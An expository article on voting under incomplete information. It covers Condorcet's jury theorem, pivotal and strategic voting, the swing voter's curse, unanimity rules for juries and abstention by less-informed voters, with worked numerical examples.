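# Rational voting without full information in large elections: the swing-voter argument and coalitional manipulation

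## Voting when the deciding facts are uncertain

The theory of voting under incomplete information belongs to game theory and to social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual opinions into decisions. It deals with elections in which people would vote differently if they knew more. Each voter has a little evidence about some fact that bears on the choice, and the count has to combine this evidence as well as the voters' preferences. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, began the subject in 1785 by calculating how likely a majority is to be right. In the 1990s, economists and political scientists pointed out that voters who think carefully about the effect of their votes may not vote in the way Condorcet's calculation requires.

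*The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an electorate choosing between a stricter pandemic policy and the status quo. More people want the restriction if the virus is dangerous than if it is mild, but nobody can observe the danger directly. Each voter forms a private judgement from her own sources, and voters cannot pool these judgements before the vote, perhaps because time is short, the procedure forbids it or the subject is awkward to discuss.

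### The two-state model

The state of the world is the unknown fact that determines the better choice, and it is H if the risk is high and L if it is low. All voters start from the same prior, the probability they give each state before receiving any private evidence. Han and colleagues set it at 0.4 for H and 0.6 for L in their main numerical example. Each voter then receives a signal, her own imperfect evidence about the state, which is either h (suggesting high risk) or l (suggesting low risk). P(h|H) is the probability of receiving h when the state is H. Signals carry information because h is more likely when the risk is high than when it is low, so P(h|H) exceeds P(h|L). The model does not require h to be more common than l when the risk is high, or rarer than l when the risk is low, and the lack of this requirement matters a good deal.

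Voters also differ in what they want. A partisan prefers the same alternative in every state, while a contingent voter wants the restriction in H and the status quo in L. The example has 20 voters: four partisans for the restriction, six partisans against it and ten contingent voters. The restriction needs 60% of the votes, which is 12. If everyone knew that the risk was high, it would get 14 votes and pass; if everyone knew that the risk was low, it would get four and fail. The informed majority decision is the alternative that would win if every voter knew the state, so here it is the restriction in H and the status quo in L. (If either partisan camp could win alone, the state would make no difference, and Han and colleagues leave that case out.)

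This standard goes back to Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1997), who asked in *Voting Behavior and Information Aggregation in Elections With Private Information* whether the winner would change if all private information became common knowledge. It is modest in one respect, since it requires only that ignorance not change the winner. The six opponents of the restriction still lose when the risk is high, and the standard does not imply that they are wrong to oppose it.

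### Voting plans and equilibrium

A voting plan specifies a vote for each signal a voter might receive. The plan can be random, such as voting for the restriction with probability 3/4 after signal h. Under informative voting, voters always vote for the alternative their signal favors. Under sincere voting, they vote for the alternative they would choose if they were deciding alone, given their signal and prior.

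These sound like the same thing, and often they are. But suppose that a week of rising case counts has made alarming evidence common whatever the truth, so that P(h|H) = 0.8 and P(h|L) = 0.6. A contingent voter who sees h updates by Bayes' rule:

P(H|h) = (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6) ≈ 0.47

The probability of high risk is still slightly below one half. If she thinks a needless restriction is exactly as bad as failing to adopt a needed one, she would keep the status quo when deciding alone. She would also keep it after l, when the probability of high risk falls to 0.25, so her sincere vote does not depend on her signal.

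Unequal stakes can also lead voters with good evidence to vote the same way whatever that evidence shows. In another example from Han and colleagues, the prior is even and signals are right 80% of the time. When the risk is high, the contingent voters value a restriction at 5 and the status quo at 0. When the risk is low, they value the restriction at 1 and the status quo at 2. After a low-risk signal (l), the restriction has an expected value of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, and the status quo has 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. These voters therefore sincerely support the restriction after either signal, and it wins in both states.

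A Bayes Nash equilibrium is a set of voting plans in which no voter can gain by changing only her own plan, given her beliefs about the state and about how the others will vote. The same election can have several equilibria, including some in which the wrong alternative wins.

### Why uncertainty changes how to vote

With two alternatives and known preferences, voters cannot gain by voting strategically. Suppose that everybody knows the risk level, and fix the votes of everyone but one. If those votes already settle the result, her ballot changes nothing. If they do not, the alternative she votes for wins. Voting against her preference therefore never helps and sometimes hurts, which is why Meir and Ghalme (2025), in *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention*, exclude it by assumption in their model. Coalitions cannot gain either. People who all want the restriction can only lower its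 chances by voting against it, and people who want opposite things cannot both gain from a deal over a single yes-or-no question.

Uncertainty about the state does not change how partisans should vote. For contingent voters, it removes one of the argument's premises, that a voter knows which alternative she prefers when her vote counts. Her vote counts only when the others are tied or nearly tied, and a tie is itself evidence about the signals they received, and so about the state. In *The Swing Voter's Curse*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995) study a version in which some voters know the state for certain and the rest know only the prior. Every voter in that version has a plan that is best whatever the others do, except the uninformed contingent voters. The problem can arise even when all voters share the same goal. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) showed in *Information Aggregation, Rationality,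 and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that sincere voting by everyone can fail to be an equilibrium in that case.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Their target was the oldest result in the field. Condorcet's jury theorem concerns an electorate without partisans, deciding by simple majority. It assumes that

- all voters share one goal, here the restriction if the risk is high and the status quo if it is low;
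- their signals are independent of one another once the state is fixed;
- each signal is right with the same probability p, greater than one half;
- everyone votes as her signal points.

The probability that the majority chooses correctly then rises with the number of voters (kept odd to avoid ties) and approaches 1. Most older proofs left the assumption about voting behaviour implicit, as Austen-Smith and Banks complained. Recent statements of the result, such as the one in *The Art of Two-Round Voting* (2025), make it explicit.

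The votes behave like tosses of a coin that is weighted towards the truth. By the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes settles near p as the tosses accumulate, and since p is above one half the correct side almost surely has the majority. For n voters the exact probability is

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. With p = 0.6, a single voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. Weaker evidence needs far more voters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, a majority passes 80% reliability at 17 voters when p is 0.6, at 71 when p is 0.55 and only at 1,771 when p is 0.51. Below one half the theorem runs backwards, as *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes: the probability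 of a correct majority falls towards 0.

Independence is the hardest of these assumptions to believe. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another's votes, but it does not stop them from reading the same misleading report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) considers voters who share such influences and are competent more often than not. Larger electorates still do better, but their reliability levels off at the probability that the shared facts point towards the truth, plus half the probability that they point neither way. If a misleading report reaches everybody one time in five, and the facts otherwise point the right way, the probability that the majority is right will not exceed 80%, however many people vote. Han and colleagues still assume that signals are independent given the state, so their results about probabilities approaching 1 are optimistic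 in the same way as Condorcet's.

### Signals that lean one way

Evidence can also mislead voters who share no common report. A signal may be right more than half the time overall but wrong more than half the time in one state. When signals are independent only given the state, the theorem requires better-than-half accuracy in each state. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann think that some asymmetry is usual: guilt may be easier to detect than innocence, or global warming easier to detect than its absence. Asymmetry does no harm as long as accuracy stays above one half in both states, but in the week of alarming case counts, accuracy in one state is not above one half.

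Suppose 101 contingent voters receive those signals, with P(h|H) = 0.8 and P(h|L) = 0.6, vote informatively, and decide by simple majority. If the risk is high, about 81 of them see h and the restriction passes almost surely. If the risk is low, about 61 still see h, and the restriction passes about 98% of the time. The low-risk arithmetic is the same as in the 60% example above, but here the majority converges on the wrong answer.

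Each voter here is competent in the ordinary sense. With a prior of 0.4 for high risk, a voter who follows her signal is right with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.56. But a majority of 101 such voters is right only about 41% of the time, barely more than the 40% prior chance that the risk is high. Adding voters makes the majority less accurate because most of their errors occur when the risk is low, so the errors don't cancel out.

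Yet the ballots do contain the answer. Support for the restriction runs at about 80% in one state and 60% in the other, and a rule that required 70% would tell them apart, choosing correctly about 99% of the time in H and 98% in L. Han and colleagues give the general condition. If everyone votes informatively and the restriction needs a share μ of the votes, the election achieves information aggregation (it chooses the informed majority decision with probability approaching 1 as the electorate grows) if and only if

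P(h|H) > μ > P(h|L).

Electoral law normally fixes μ in advance, regardless of which way the evidence on a particular question leans. Partisans can also cause informative voting to produce the wrong outcome, even when signals are accurate in both states. Han and colleagues consider an electorate with a 60% threshold, where 20% are partisans for the restriction, 30% are partisans against it, and the contingent half receive signals that are right 75% of the time in H and 80% in L. When the risk is high, the restriction's expected vote share is only 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 57.5%, so informative voting tends to defeat it even though an informed majority would pass it.

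If the 101 voters vote sincerely and regard the two mistakes as equally bad, they all vote for the status quo, for the reason given earlier, and the restriction fails in both states instead of passing in both. A plan between the two would work, in which each voter votes against the restriction after l and votes for it with probability 5/7 after h. Expected support is then about 57% when the risk is high and 43% when it is low, and the majority is right about 93% of the time in either state.

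### One vote or many

No voter can bring that plan about by herself. When the risk is low and the others vote informatively, the restriction leads by about 61 votes to 40, so changing one ballot would not change the result. A single vote matters even less in larger electorates. Meir and Ghalme note that the chance of a tie shrinks in proportion to 1/√n when the electorate is evenly divided, and exponentially fast when either side has a lasting lead. In a Bayes Nash equilibrium, each voter's plan is nevertheless judged only by how it does in a tie, because her ballot does not affect the result otherwise.

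A three-voter example from Han and colleagues shows how much such a test can miss. One voter always wants the restriction, one never does, and the third is contingent. The two partisans vote their preferences and cancel out, the contingent voter follows her signal, and nobody gains by changing her plan alone. If the prior is even and signals are right 60% of the time in each state, the contingent voter gets the alternative she wants 60% of the time. If all three voted informatively, she would get it 64.8% of the time, and the partisans would lose nothing, because the restriction would still pass half the time overall. The original plans therefore pass the one-voter test but fail tests that allow joint departures, such as strong equilibrium. The bargain is fragile, because once the others vote informatively, the partisan who favours the restriction can raise its chances from 50% to 74% by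 breaking the agreement. Under coalition-proof equilibrium, a weaker test, pacts of this sort don't count against a set of plans.

The dispute is over whether a rational voter should consider what her vote alone would change, with everyone else's voting plan held fixed, or what a group voting as she does would change.

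## The case for voting as if your vote decides

Austen-Smith and Banks argued that a voter should vote as if her ballot decides the election, even though it almost never will. Her ballot changes the result only if the other votes are tied, so any reason to cast it one way rather than the other must come from that case. She should therefore ask which alternative is better given that the other votes are tied, and vote for it even if her own signal favours the other alternative.

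Bidders at auctions face a similar problem, known as the winner's curse. Suppose ten oil companies bid for a tract whose value none of them knows. Their estimates are right on average, but if the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of the ten typically lies about one and a half standard deviations above the truth. A company that simply bids its own estimate therefore tends to win when it has overestimated, and then it loses money. Its bid matters only if it wins, so it should value the tract as if every rival's estimate were lower. Barelli, Bhattacharya and Siga (2021) point out in *Full Information Equivalence in Large Elections* that theorists have known of the link between auctions and elections since at least 1997. In practice, a company that overbids will see its loss, whereas a voter who ignores what a tie would imply will almost never find out that it mattered.

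### What a tie reveals

Han and colleagues illustrate the argument with signals for which P(h|H) = 0.9 and P(h|L) = 0.4. Suppose that all voters are contingent, the prior is even, the two mistakes are equally bad and a simple majority decides. A voter who sees h and decides alone puts the probability of high risk at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or about 69%, so she chooses the restriction.

Now add 2k other voters who all follow their signals. They tie when exactly k of them see h, and the chance of that depends on the state:

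P(tie|H) / P(tie|L) = (0.9 × 0.1)ᵏ / (0.4 × 0.6)ᵏ = (0.09 / 0.24)ᵏ = 0.375ᵏ

The number of ways to arrange k signals of each kind is the same in both states, so it cancels. With ten other voters, k is 5. If the risk is high, about nine of the ten should see h, and a five–five split happens about 0.15% of the time. If the risk is low, about four should see h, and the same split happens 20% of the time. A tie is therefore strong evidence of low risk. It multiplies the odds of high risk by about 0.0074, while her own h signal multiplies them by only 2.25. The probability of high risk is about 1.6%, so she should vote for the status quo despite her own signal.

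Even with only two other voters, the odds of H are 2.25 × 0.375 ≈ 0.84, or a probability of 46%, and she votes against her signal.

The result depends on the signals being more accurate in one state than in the other. If they were right 80% of the time in both, a tie would be equally likely in both, because 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2 × 0.8, and she could follow her own signal. Condorcet's calculation usually assumes this symmetry, which is one reason the problem went unnoticed for so long.

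### When everyone reasons this way

The advice to vote for the status quo depended on the others following their signals. If all eleven voters voted for the status quo, the restriction would fail in both states. This is a Bayes Nash equilibrium because no single ballot could change the result, but the voters make no use of their evidence.

A better equilibrium has voters follow their signals only part of the time. Everyone votes for the status quo after l, and for the restriction with some probability β after h. Lowering β from 1 reduces support for the restriction in both states, and this makes a tie less surprising when the risk is high and more surprising when it is low. At the right β, the evidence from a tie exactly offsets a voter's own h, so she is indifferent between the two ballots and willing to randomise. With eleven voters this happens at β ≈ 0.83. In very large electorates her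 own signal counts for little beside the tie, so a tie has to be about equally likely in both states. Expected support must then lie equally far above one half in H and below it in L:

β × P(h|H) + β × P(h|L) = 1, so β = 1 / (0.9 + 0.4) ≈ 0.77

Support for the restriction is then about 69% when the risk is high and 31% when it is low. The same formula gives the 5/7 that helped the 101 voters in the week of alarming case counts.

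The eleven voters gain from this. If they all follow their signals, the majority is right about 88% of the time, and nearly all its errors are needless restrictions. At β = 0.83 it is right about 92% of the time. If three of them always vote for the status quo and the other eight follow their signals, the majority is right almost 96% of the time, and nobody gains by departing alone. *Condorcet's Jury Theorem without Symmetry* (Heese and Lauermann, 2024) describes the same arrangement for voting rules that favour one side, where a fixed group of voters offsets the bias. The voters must know who belongs to which group, which is easy to arrange on a committee but hard in a city.

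In a large electorate with these signals, if everyone follows their signal, the majority is also almost always right, because 0.9 and 0.4 lie on either side of one half. The possible gain from voting otherwise is then so small that a test that ignores tiny gains would accept informative voting. *Common value elections with private information and informative priors* (Mengel and Rivas, 2017) finds that when voters may abstain, there are equilibria in which some people still vote against useful signals in small elections, but not in large ones.

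### Why the best plan is an equilibrium

The plans that improved the eleven voters' decisions were also equilibria, an example of a general result McLennan proved in 1998. If all voters want the same thing, any set of voting plans gives them all the same expected payoff. If one voter could gain by changing her plan in the set with the highest payoff, everyone else would gain too, so that set would not have been the best. The best set is therefore a Bayes Nash equilibrium. Barelli and colleagues extend this to any number of alternatives, showing that if any set of plans would make a large electorate choose correctly, some equilibrium does too.

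When voters have common interests, the best equilibrium is at least as good as informative voting, sincere voting or any other rule they might follow, so strategic voters need not do worse than honest ones. But the proof covers only the best equilibrium, and others can be poor. Heese and Lauermann give an example with an even prior and signals that are equally accurate in both states. Three voters follow their signals. Half of the rest always vote for one alternative and half always vote for the other, so their votes cancel and the three decide the election. If each signal is right 60% of the time, the result is right 64.8% of the time, however large the electorate is.

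None of the voters who ignore their signals can gain by using them. A voter who always votes for the restriction affects the outcome only when two of the three saw h and one saw l. If she saw l herself, the four signals balance and she is indifferent, so she may as well vote for the restriction. The same reasoning applies to a voter assigned to the status quo, whose vote matters when the split is reversed. The two can disagree because their votes matter in different circumstances.

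Heese and Lauermann show, however, that the example fails if every voter has even a tiny chance of being a partisan for either side. Each voter's ballot then matters in nearly the same circumstances as anyone else's, and every equilibrium in which all voters have some chance of being pivotal chooses correctly in the limit. But Ekmekci and Lauermann (2022), in *Information aggregation in Poisson elections*, find that when the size of the electorate is random, bad equilibria also exist whenever expected turnout depends on the state. A close race is more likely to end in an exact tie when fewer people vote, so a tie is also evidence for the state with the lower turnout.

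### Voters who want different things

McLennan's proof fails once voters' interests differ, because a change that benefits one voter may harm another. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's 1997 result is therefore more important for elections. In their model, the state varies continuously, and voters differ in how high the risk must be before they want the restriction, with some wanting it at almost any level and some at almost none. The election still aggregates information in equilibrium.

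It does so even though the share of voters whose vote depends on their signal falls towards zero as the electorate grows. A tie in a large electorate is such strong evidence about the state that one more signal changes almost no one's mind. Only voters who would be nearly indifferent at that level of risk still respond to their signals.

A small share of voters can carry the result if they follow their signals. Suppose that a million people vote and only 10,000 of them follow their signals, again with P(h|H) = 0.9 and P(h|L) = 0.4. These voters give the restriction about 9,000 votes when the risk is high and 4,000 when it is low. If the other 990,000 split so that 6,500 votes from this group would produce an exact tie, the restriction gets 2,500 votes more than half when the risk is high and 2,500 fewer than half when it is low. The standard deviation of the total is at most 500 votes, so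 the right side wins almost every time, with a share of 50.25%. This fits another of their findings, that if a candidate needs x percent to win, she will almost certainly get very close to x percent.

The balance among the other 990,000 has to be very precise, and voters can only achieve it if they know how preferences are distributed. If support among people who ignore their signals could be 5,000 votes higher or lower than expected, that error would outweigh the 2,500. Feddersen and Pesendorfer acknowledge that elections generally fail to match the fully informed result when the distribution of preferences is itself uncertain. The distribution is likely to be uncertain in almost any national electorate.

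### Unanimity

Other voting rules change when a vote matters. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's survey *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting* (1999) gives an example in which three jurors must be unanimous to convict. The defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, each juror's signal is right 80% of the time, and each wants a conviction only if the probability of guilt exceeds 70%. If one juror's signal points to innocence and the other two follow theirs, her vote matters only when both of them vote to convict. Two signals then point to guilt and one to innocence, so the probability of guilt is 80% and she votes to convict. Under majority rule, her vote would matter only if the other two disagreed, and she could safely follow her signal.

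In larger juries, jurors who see signs of innocence still vote to convict with some probability in equilibrium. For twelve jurors with the same signals and the same standard of doubt, that probability is about 0.71, and the jury convicts about 4% of innocent defendants and 49% of guilty ones. If seven votes were enough to convict, following one's signal would be an equilibrium, and the jury would convict about 0.4% of innocent defendants and 98% of guilty ones. Requiring unanimity, which is meant to protect the innocent, therefore makes an innocent defendant roughly ten times as likely to be convicted.

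Adding jurors doesn't help. As the jury grows, the share of innocent defendants convicted approaches 5%, and more than half of the guilty still go free. Feddersen and Pesendorfer proved in 1998 that these errors persist under unanimity but vanish under every other fixed threshold. The unanimity rule is at fault, not pivotal reasoning. If all twelve jurors followed their signals alone, they would almost never convict an innocent defendant but would convict only 7% of the guilty, which is worse by their own standard.

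Real juries deliberate, and a split jury usually leads to a new trial rather than an acquittal. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds these features and finds general conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium and unanimity beats every other rule. With retrials, a juror's vote matters whether the others all want to convict or all want to acquit, so being pivotal is no longer strong evidence of guilt. Feddersen and Pesendorfer reply in *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting* that retrials use up many jurors' signals, and that one jury of the same combined size would make fewer errors by simple majority. This debate has little bearing on mass elections, which almost never require unanimity.

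### Ties that almost never happen

The obvious complaint is that the whole argument rests on an event no voter expects to see. The numbers are indeed extreme. By a standard result that Heese and Lauermann use, if each of 2k others supports the restriction with probability q, the chance of a tie shrinks roughly as

exp(−2kD), where D = −½ ln[4q(1 − q)]

D is zero in an evenly divided electorate and grows as the race gets more lopsided. Under informative voting with the 0.9 and 0.4 signals, D is 0.51 when the risk is high and 0.02 when it is low. With 1,000 other voters, a tie happens about three times in 100 billion elections when the risk is low, and practically never when it is high. Ties are even rarer in the better equilibrium, at less than one in 10³⁶, because the right side has a comfortable lead in both states.

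The complaint that a tie is unlikely fails logically, because multiplying one ballot's advantage over another by a tiny probability shrinks the advantage but does not reverse it. If a voter cares only about the outcome, the possibility of a tie is still her only reason to choose one ballot over another.

But people also care about things other than the outcome. If the right decision is worth a million dollars to a voter, and their vote has three chances in 100 billion of deciding the election, choosing the better ballot is worth about three thousandths of a cent. Any small satisfaction from voting honestly outweighs that, and so does the effort of doing the calculation. The argument therefore shows how someone who cares only about the outcome should vote, but it gives ordinary people very little reason to vote that way unless the electorate is small or closely divided.

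The argument can also require voters to know the accuracy of other people's evidence to within one percentage point, which no voter does. Suppose that signals are right 80% of the time in both states, so that a tie among 1,000 other voters is uninformative. If their accuracy is instead 81% when the risk is high, the same tie favours low risk by a factor of about 275 million.

Acharya and Meirowitz (2014) make a related criticism in *Sincere Voting in Large Elections*. In the standard model, a voter who imagines a tie drastically changes her beliefs about the state of the world but hardly changes her beliefs about the other voters. Acharya and Meirowitz find this odd, since she may well know more about the state of the world than about the motives and attentiveness of thousands of strangers. Someone who expected a landslide and found a dead heat would probably conclude that she had misjudged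 the electorate.

Acharya and Meirowitz (2017) add voters who receive no evidence either way, and make their number uncertain. Suppose there is a 1% chance that 90% of the electorate has no evidence, and that otherwise everybody has the 0.9 and 0.4 signals. If the uninformed vote for the restriction about 48% of the time, total support in the uninformed case is 52.5% when the risk is high and 47.5% when it is low. Ties are far more common there than in the ordinary case, so in a large electorate a tie is evidence that most voters were uninformed. A tie is no longer evidence about whether the risk is high or low, because 52.5% and 47.5% are equally far from one half. Informed voters therefore have only their own signals to go on, and they vote sincerely. Acharya and Meirowitz show that the expected number of uninformed voters can be arbitrarily small, provided the electorate is large enough.

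This both defends and corrects pivotal reasoning. Voters still consider what a tie would imply, but they no longer have to vote against their evidence.

### Doubts about the evidence itself

Slight doubt among voters about how accurate their signals are has a much worse effect. In *The fragility of information aggregation in large elections* (Mandler 2012), this doubt can make a large electorate almost certain to elect the candidate who is worse according to the combined signals.

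Suppose there is a 90% chance that the evidence is good, in which case signals are right 70% of the time in both states, and a 10% chance that it is corrupt, in which case they are right only 40% of the time. Taken alone, a signal is still worth following. But if the 2k others follow theirs, the chance of a tie is proportional to (0.7 × 0.3)ᵏ = 0.21ᵏ when the evidence is good and (0.4 × 0.6)ᵏ = 0.24ᵏ when it is corrupt. A tie therefore makes corruption more likely. Once there are 44 others, it does so by enough that a voter who sees h should vote for the status quo. If the chance of corruption is one in a hundred, this takes 80 others, and if it is one in a thousand, 114.

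Now suppose all 45 voters vote against their signals. For each voter, the other 44 are tied in the same cases as before, a tie still suggests corruption, and she still does best by voting against her signal. Voting this way is a Bayes Nash equilibrium, and it produces the wrong result about nine times in ten.

Barelli and colleagues offer a partial defence by showing that the evidence in Mandler's model may be impossible to aggregate by voting. In this example, the share of voters who see h settles near 30%, 40%, 60% or 70%, which indicate low, high, low and high risk respectively. Support for the restriction can only rise or only fall as h becomes more common, so no voting plan can produce the right result in all four cases, even if voters commit to it in advance. They compare this to voters who need to know whether a candidate is moderate or extreme but receive signals only about whether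 he leans left or right.

That explains why the election can't be perfect, but voters can do much better than the equilibrium just described. Under a plan that passes the restriction only when more than about 65% of voters see h, a large electorate would fail in just one of the four cases and be right 95% of the time. By McLennan's argument, some equilibrium does at least about as well. The bad equilibrium also exists because no single voter can gain by leaving it, although all 45 would gain if they left together.

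## The case for leaving the decision to better-informed voters

Voters in the examples so far have nearly always had to choose a side. In real elections they can also abstain, and many do so even when voting would take no extra effort. In Illinois in 1994, 3,106,566 people voted for governor, but only 2,144,200 voted on a proposed amendment to the state constitution. Fatigue doesn't explain why almost a million people left the amendment blank, because Illinois puts constitutional questions first on the ballot. Feddersen and Pesendorfer begin *The Swing Voter's Curse* with these figures, and argue that people who know little about a question have a reason to let others decide it.

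Their main example is easy to adapt to the pandemic restriction. Everyone wants the restriction if the risk is high and the status quo if it is low. At least one voter knows for certain which it is, but nobody knows how many such voters there are. The other voters know only that the risk is low with probability 0.9.

Suppose the uninformed voters all vote for the status quo because they see only a 10% chance that the restriction is the right choice. If the risk is low, the informed voters join them and the vote is unanimous, so no single ballot can change the result. A close result is possible only if the risk is high and the informed vote for the restriction. An uninformed voter can therefore change the result only when the restriction is the right choice, so she should vote for it even though she thinks it is probably wrong. But if all the uninformed voters do this, a close result is possible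 only when the risk is low, so she should vote for the status quo.

If the other uninformed voters abstain, her ballot matters only when there is exactly one informed voter. A vote for the status quo then changes nothing if the risk is low, but if the risk is high it creates a tie, which a coin toss settles. Overall, voting for the status quo lowers the chance of the right result by five percentage points, and voting for the restriction lowers it by 45. Because of this effect, called the swing voter's curse, she does best to abstain too, even though voting is free and she is 90% sure which side is better.

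### Cancelling the partisans

The full model adds partisans. Each person is a partisan for the status quo with probability p₀, a partisan for the restriction with probability p₁, or a contingent voter with probability pᵢ. Each contingent voter knows the state with probability q. The size of the electorate is slightly uncertain. Only the uninformed contingent voters, a share pᵢ(1 − q) of the population, lack an obvious best vote.

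Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove four propositions about them. The first is that an uninformed voter who is indifferent between voting for the two sides strictly prefers to abstain. The reason is easiest to see when the partisans balance. The informed all vote for the right side, so it is more often one vote ahead than one vote behind. A mistaken vote therefore has more chances to spoil a correct result than a correct vote has to fix a wrong one, so a voter who cannot tell which she is casting should expect to do harm.

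How many of the uninformed should vote, then? Suppose the status quo has more partisans, and let x be the share of the population who are uninformed and vote for the restriction. The right side's expected lead, as a share of the population, is

pᵢq − (p₀ − p₁) + x if the risk is high, and

pᵢq + (p₀ − p₁) − x if the risk is low.

When x is zero, the race is closer if the risk is high. In a large electorate a tie is then very strong evidence of high risk, by the calculation in the previous section, and every uninformed voter wants to support the restriction. When x is larger than p₀ − p₁, the race is closer if the risk is low, and they all want to support the status quo. Only at x = p₀ − p₁ is a tie about equally likely in both states. The uninformed who vote have then cancelled the partisan lead exactly, and the rest, who have no reason to prefer either side, abstain. Their share of the population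 is

pᵢ(1 − q) − |p₀ − p₁|.

This is the third proposition, and the second covers electorates in which the uninformed are too few to cancel the lead. Suppose that 45% of people are partisans for the status quo, 20% are partisans for the restriction, 14% are informed and 21% are uninformed. The uninformed cannot make up the 25-point gap, so they all vote for the restriction, even if they think the risk is probably low. The restriction gets 55% of the vote when the risk is high and 41% when it is low, so the right option wins in both cases.

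The fourth proposition generalises this. As the electorate grows, the probability that the election produces the informed majority decision approaches 1, except when the number of contingent voters exactly equals the partisan lead.

### A numerical example

Feddersen and Pesendorfer illustrate the formula with p₀ = 0.36 and p₁ = 0.28, the shares of American voters who called themselves Democrats and Republicans in 1990. The remaining 36% are contingent voters. They then ask how many of these must be informed for the winner to have a margin of 5%. All of the margin comes from the informed, so as a share of the votes cast it is

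pᵢq / [1 − pᵢ(1 − q) + |p₀ − p₁|].

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives q ≈ 0.105, which they round to 0.10. Of every 100 people, 36 always vote for the status quo, 28 always vote for the restriction, 3.6 know the state and 32.4 do not. If eight of the uninformed vote for the restriction and the other 24.4 abstain, the two sides are tied at 36 and the 3.6 informed voters decide the election.

The votes per 100 people show why the uninformed should neither follow their prior nor all stay at home:

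| What the uninformed do | Restriction v. status quo, high risk | Restriction v. status quo, low risk |
|---|---|---|
| All vote for the status quo | 31.6 v. 68.4 | 28 v. 72 |
| All abstain | 31.6 v. 36 | 28 v. 39.6 |
| 8 vote for the restriction, 24.4 abstain | 39.6 v. 36 | 36 v. 39.6 |

The right side wins in both states only under the last plan, which works provided that voters judge the partisan lead correctly.

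The formula for abstention omits the prior because its effect is tiny in a large electorate. If the uninformed are 90% sure that the risk is low, they allow for this by casting about two dozen fewer votes than they would need to fully cancel the status quo's partisans. A tie is then roughly nine times as likely when the risk is high as when it is low, which offsets the prior. Two dozen votes is a large share of the 80 needed for exact cancellation among 1,000 people, but a negligible share of the 80,000 needed among a million.

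In the model, turnout can also rise as the race becomes less close. If q rises from 0.10 to 0.30, abstention falls from 24% to 17% and the margin grows from 5% to 13%. More people vote even though each is less likely to decide the result, whereas the usual theory is that people vote because the race is close. About a third of contingent voters turn out in the example, close to the 37% of American independents who said they had voted in 1990. But every partisan in the model votes, while only 53% to 55% of actual partisans said they had voted. Feddersen and Pesendorfer offer the numbers as an illustration, not a test.

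### When everybody knows a little

Few people are either certain or completely ignorant, and those in between have very little reason to abstain in this example. The right side is one vote ahead only 1.1 times as often as it is one vote behind (39.6 divided by 36), so a person whose evidence is right 53% of the time would do better to vote on it than to abstain.

In *Aggregating Information by Voting*, McMurray (2013) lets expertise vary by degree. All voters share one goal and initially consider the two possible states of the world equally likely. Each voter receives a signal about the true state that is correct with some probability between 50% and 100%. She knows her own signal's accuracy and the distribution of accuracy in the population. In equilibrium, voters whose accuracy is above a threshold T vote according to their signals, and those below it abstain.

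A voter exactly at the threshold is right with probability T and wrong with probability 1 − T. She is indifferent about voting if T/(1 − T) equals the chance that a wrong vote would matter divided by the chance that a right vote would. In a large electorate, this ratio approaches the square root of the ratio of right votes to wrong votes. So if m is the average accuracy of those who vote,

T/(1 − T) = √[m/(1 − m)].

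If accuracy is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, then m = (1 + T)/2 and the solution is T = 1/√2, or about 0.71. 59% of the electorate then votes, including some people whose accuracy is below the population average of 75%.

A voter who is right 80% of the time has no more reason to abstain in an electorate of millions than in a small one, even if hundreds of thousands of people know more than she does. Signals here are equally accurate in both states, so an exact tie is no evidence about the state. Her only reason for doubt is that the right side is more often one vote ahead than one vote behind. The ratio of those two chances depends on how accurate the voters are, not on how many there are.

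Turnout is similar with other distributions of expertise. It is 52% if high expertise is rarer than low expertise, and 56% if, in addition, even the best-informed person is right only 51% of the time. The winning margin is 1% in this last case, compared with roughly 50% and 70% in the other two. McMurray thinks the last case most closely resembles real elections.

He also considers an electorate in which a fifth of the people are infallible and accuracy is evenly spread among the rest. He puts the threshold at 75%, so half of the fallible vote. This is slightly too low, because he counts the infallible as a fifth of those who vote, but at that threshold they would be a third. The corrected threshold is about 79%, and about 42% of the fallible vote. If the other four-fifths were each right 55% of the time, the threshold would be at least 57%, and they would all abstain.

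Better information can raise or lower turnout. A person who learns more becomes more willing to vote, but her learning gives everyone else more reason to defer. As a rule of thumb, McMurray suggests that someone unsure whether to vote should guess the turnout and compare herself with the marginal voter. If she expects 75% of people to vote, she should vote unless she is among the least-informed quarter. This requires her to know where she ranks, and people who overrate their knowledge will vote too often.

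### Evidence left unused

In McMurray's model, the election loses the useful evidence that abstainers have. This looks like a serious objection to abstaining, since 41% of the electorate abstains in the evenly spread case and every one of them is more likely to be right than wrong.

A ballot counts the same however good the evidence behind it, so less-informed voters can outvote a better-informed one. Suppose one person is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. If all three vote, the majority is right 79% of the time. If the two abstain, the result is right 90% of the time. Their evidence is useful, but too weak to justify outvoting the expert. If votes could carry weights, the best rule would weight each person by the logarithm of the odds that she is right. The expert would then outweigh five people with 60% accuracy, but not six. Weak evidence does add up, and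 a majority of 41 such people is right about as often as the expert, so moderately informed people should still vote in a large electorate.

McMurray uses McLennan's argument about voters with a common goal to prove that the best possible threshold is also an equilibrium. Pressing more people to vote would make the result less reliable, and so would discouraging those who are only moderately informed. His theorem also offers a way to answer the complaint that nobody thinks about ties, since a voter can instead ask which people ought to vote if the group is to decide well, and then follow her own answer.

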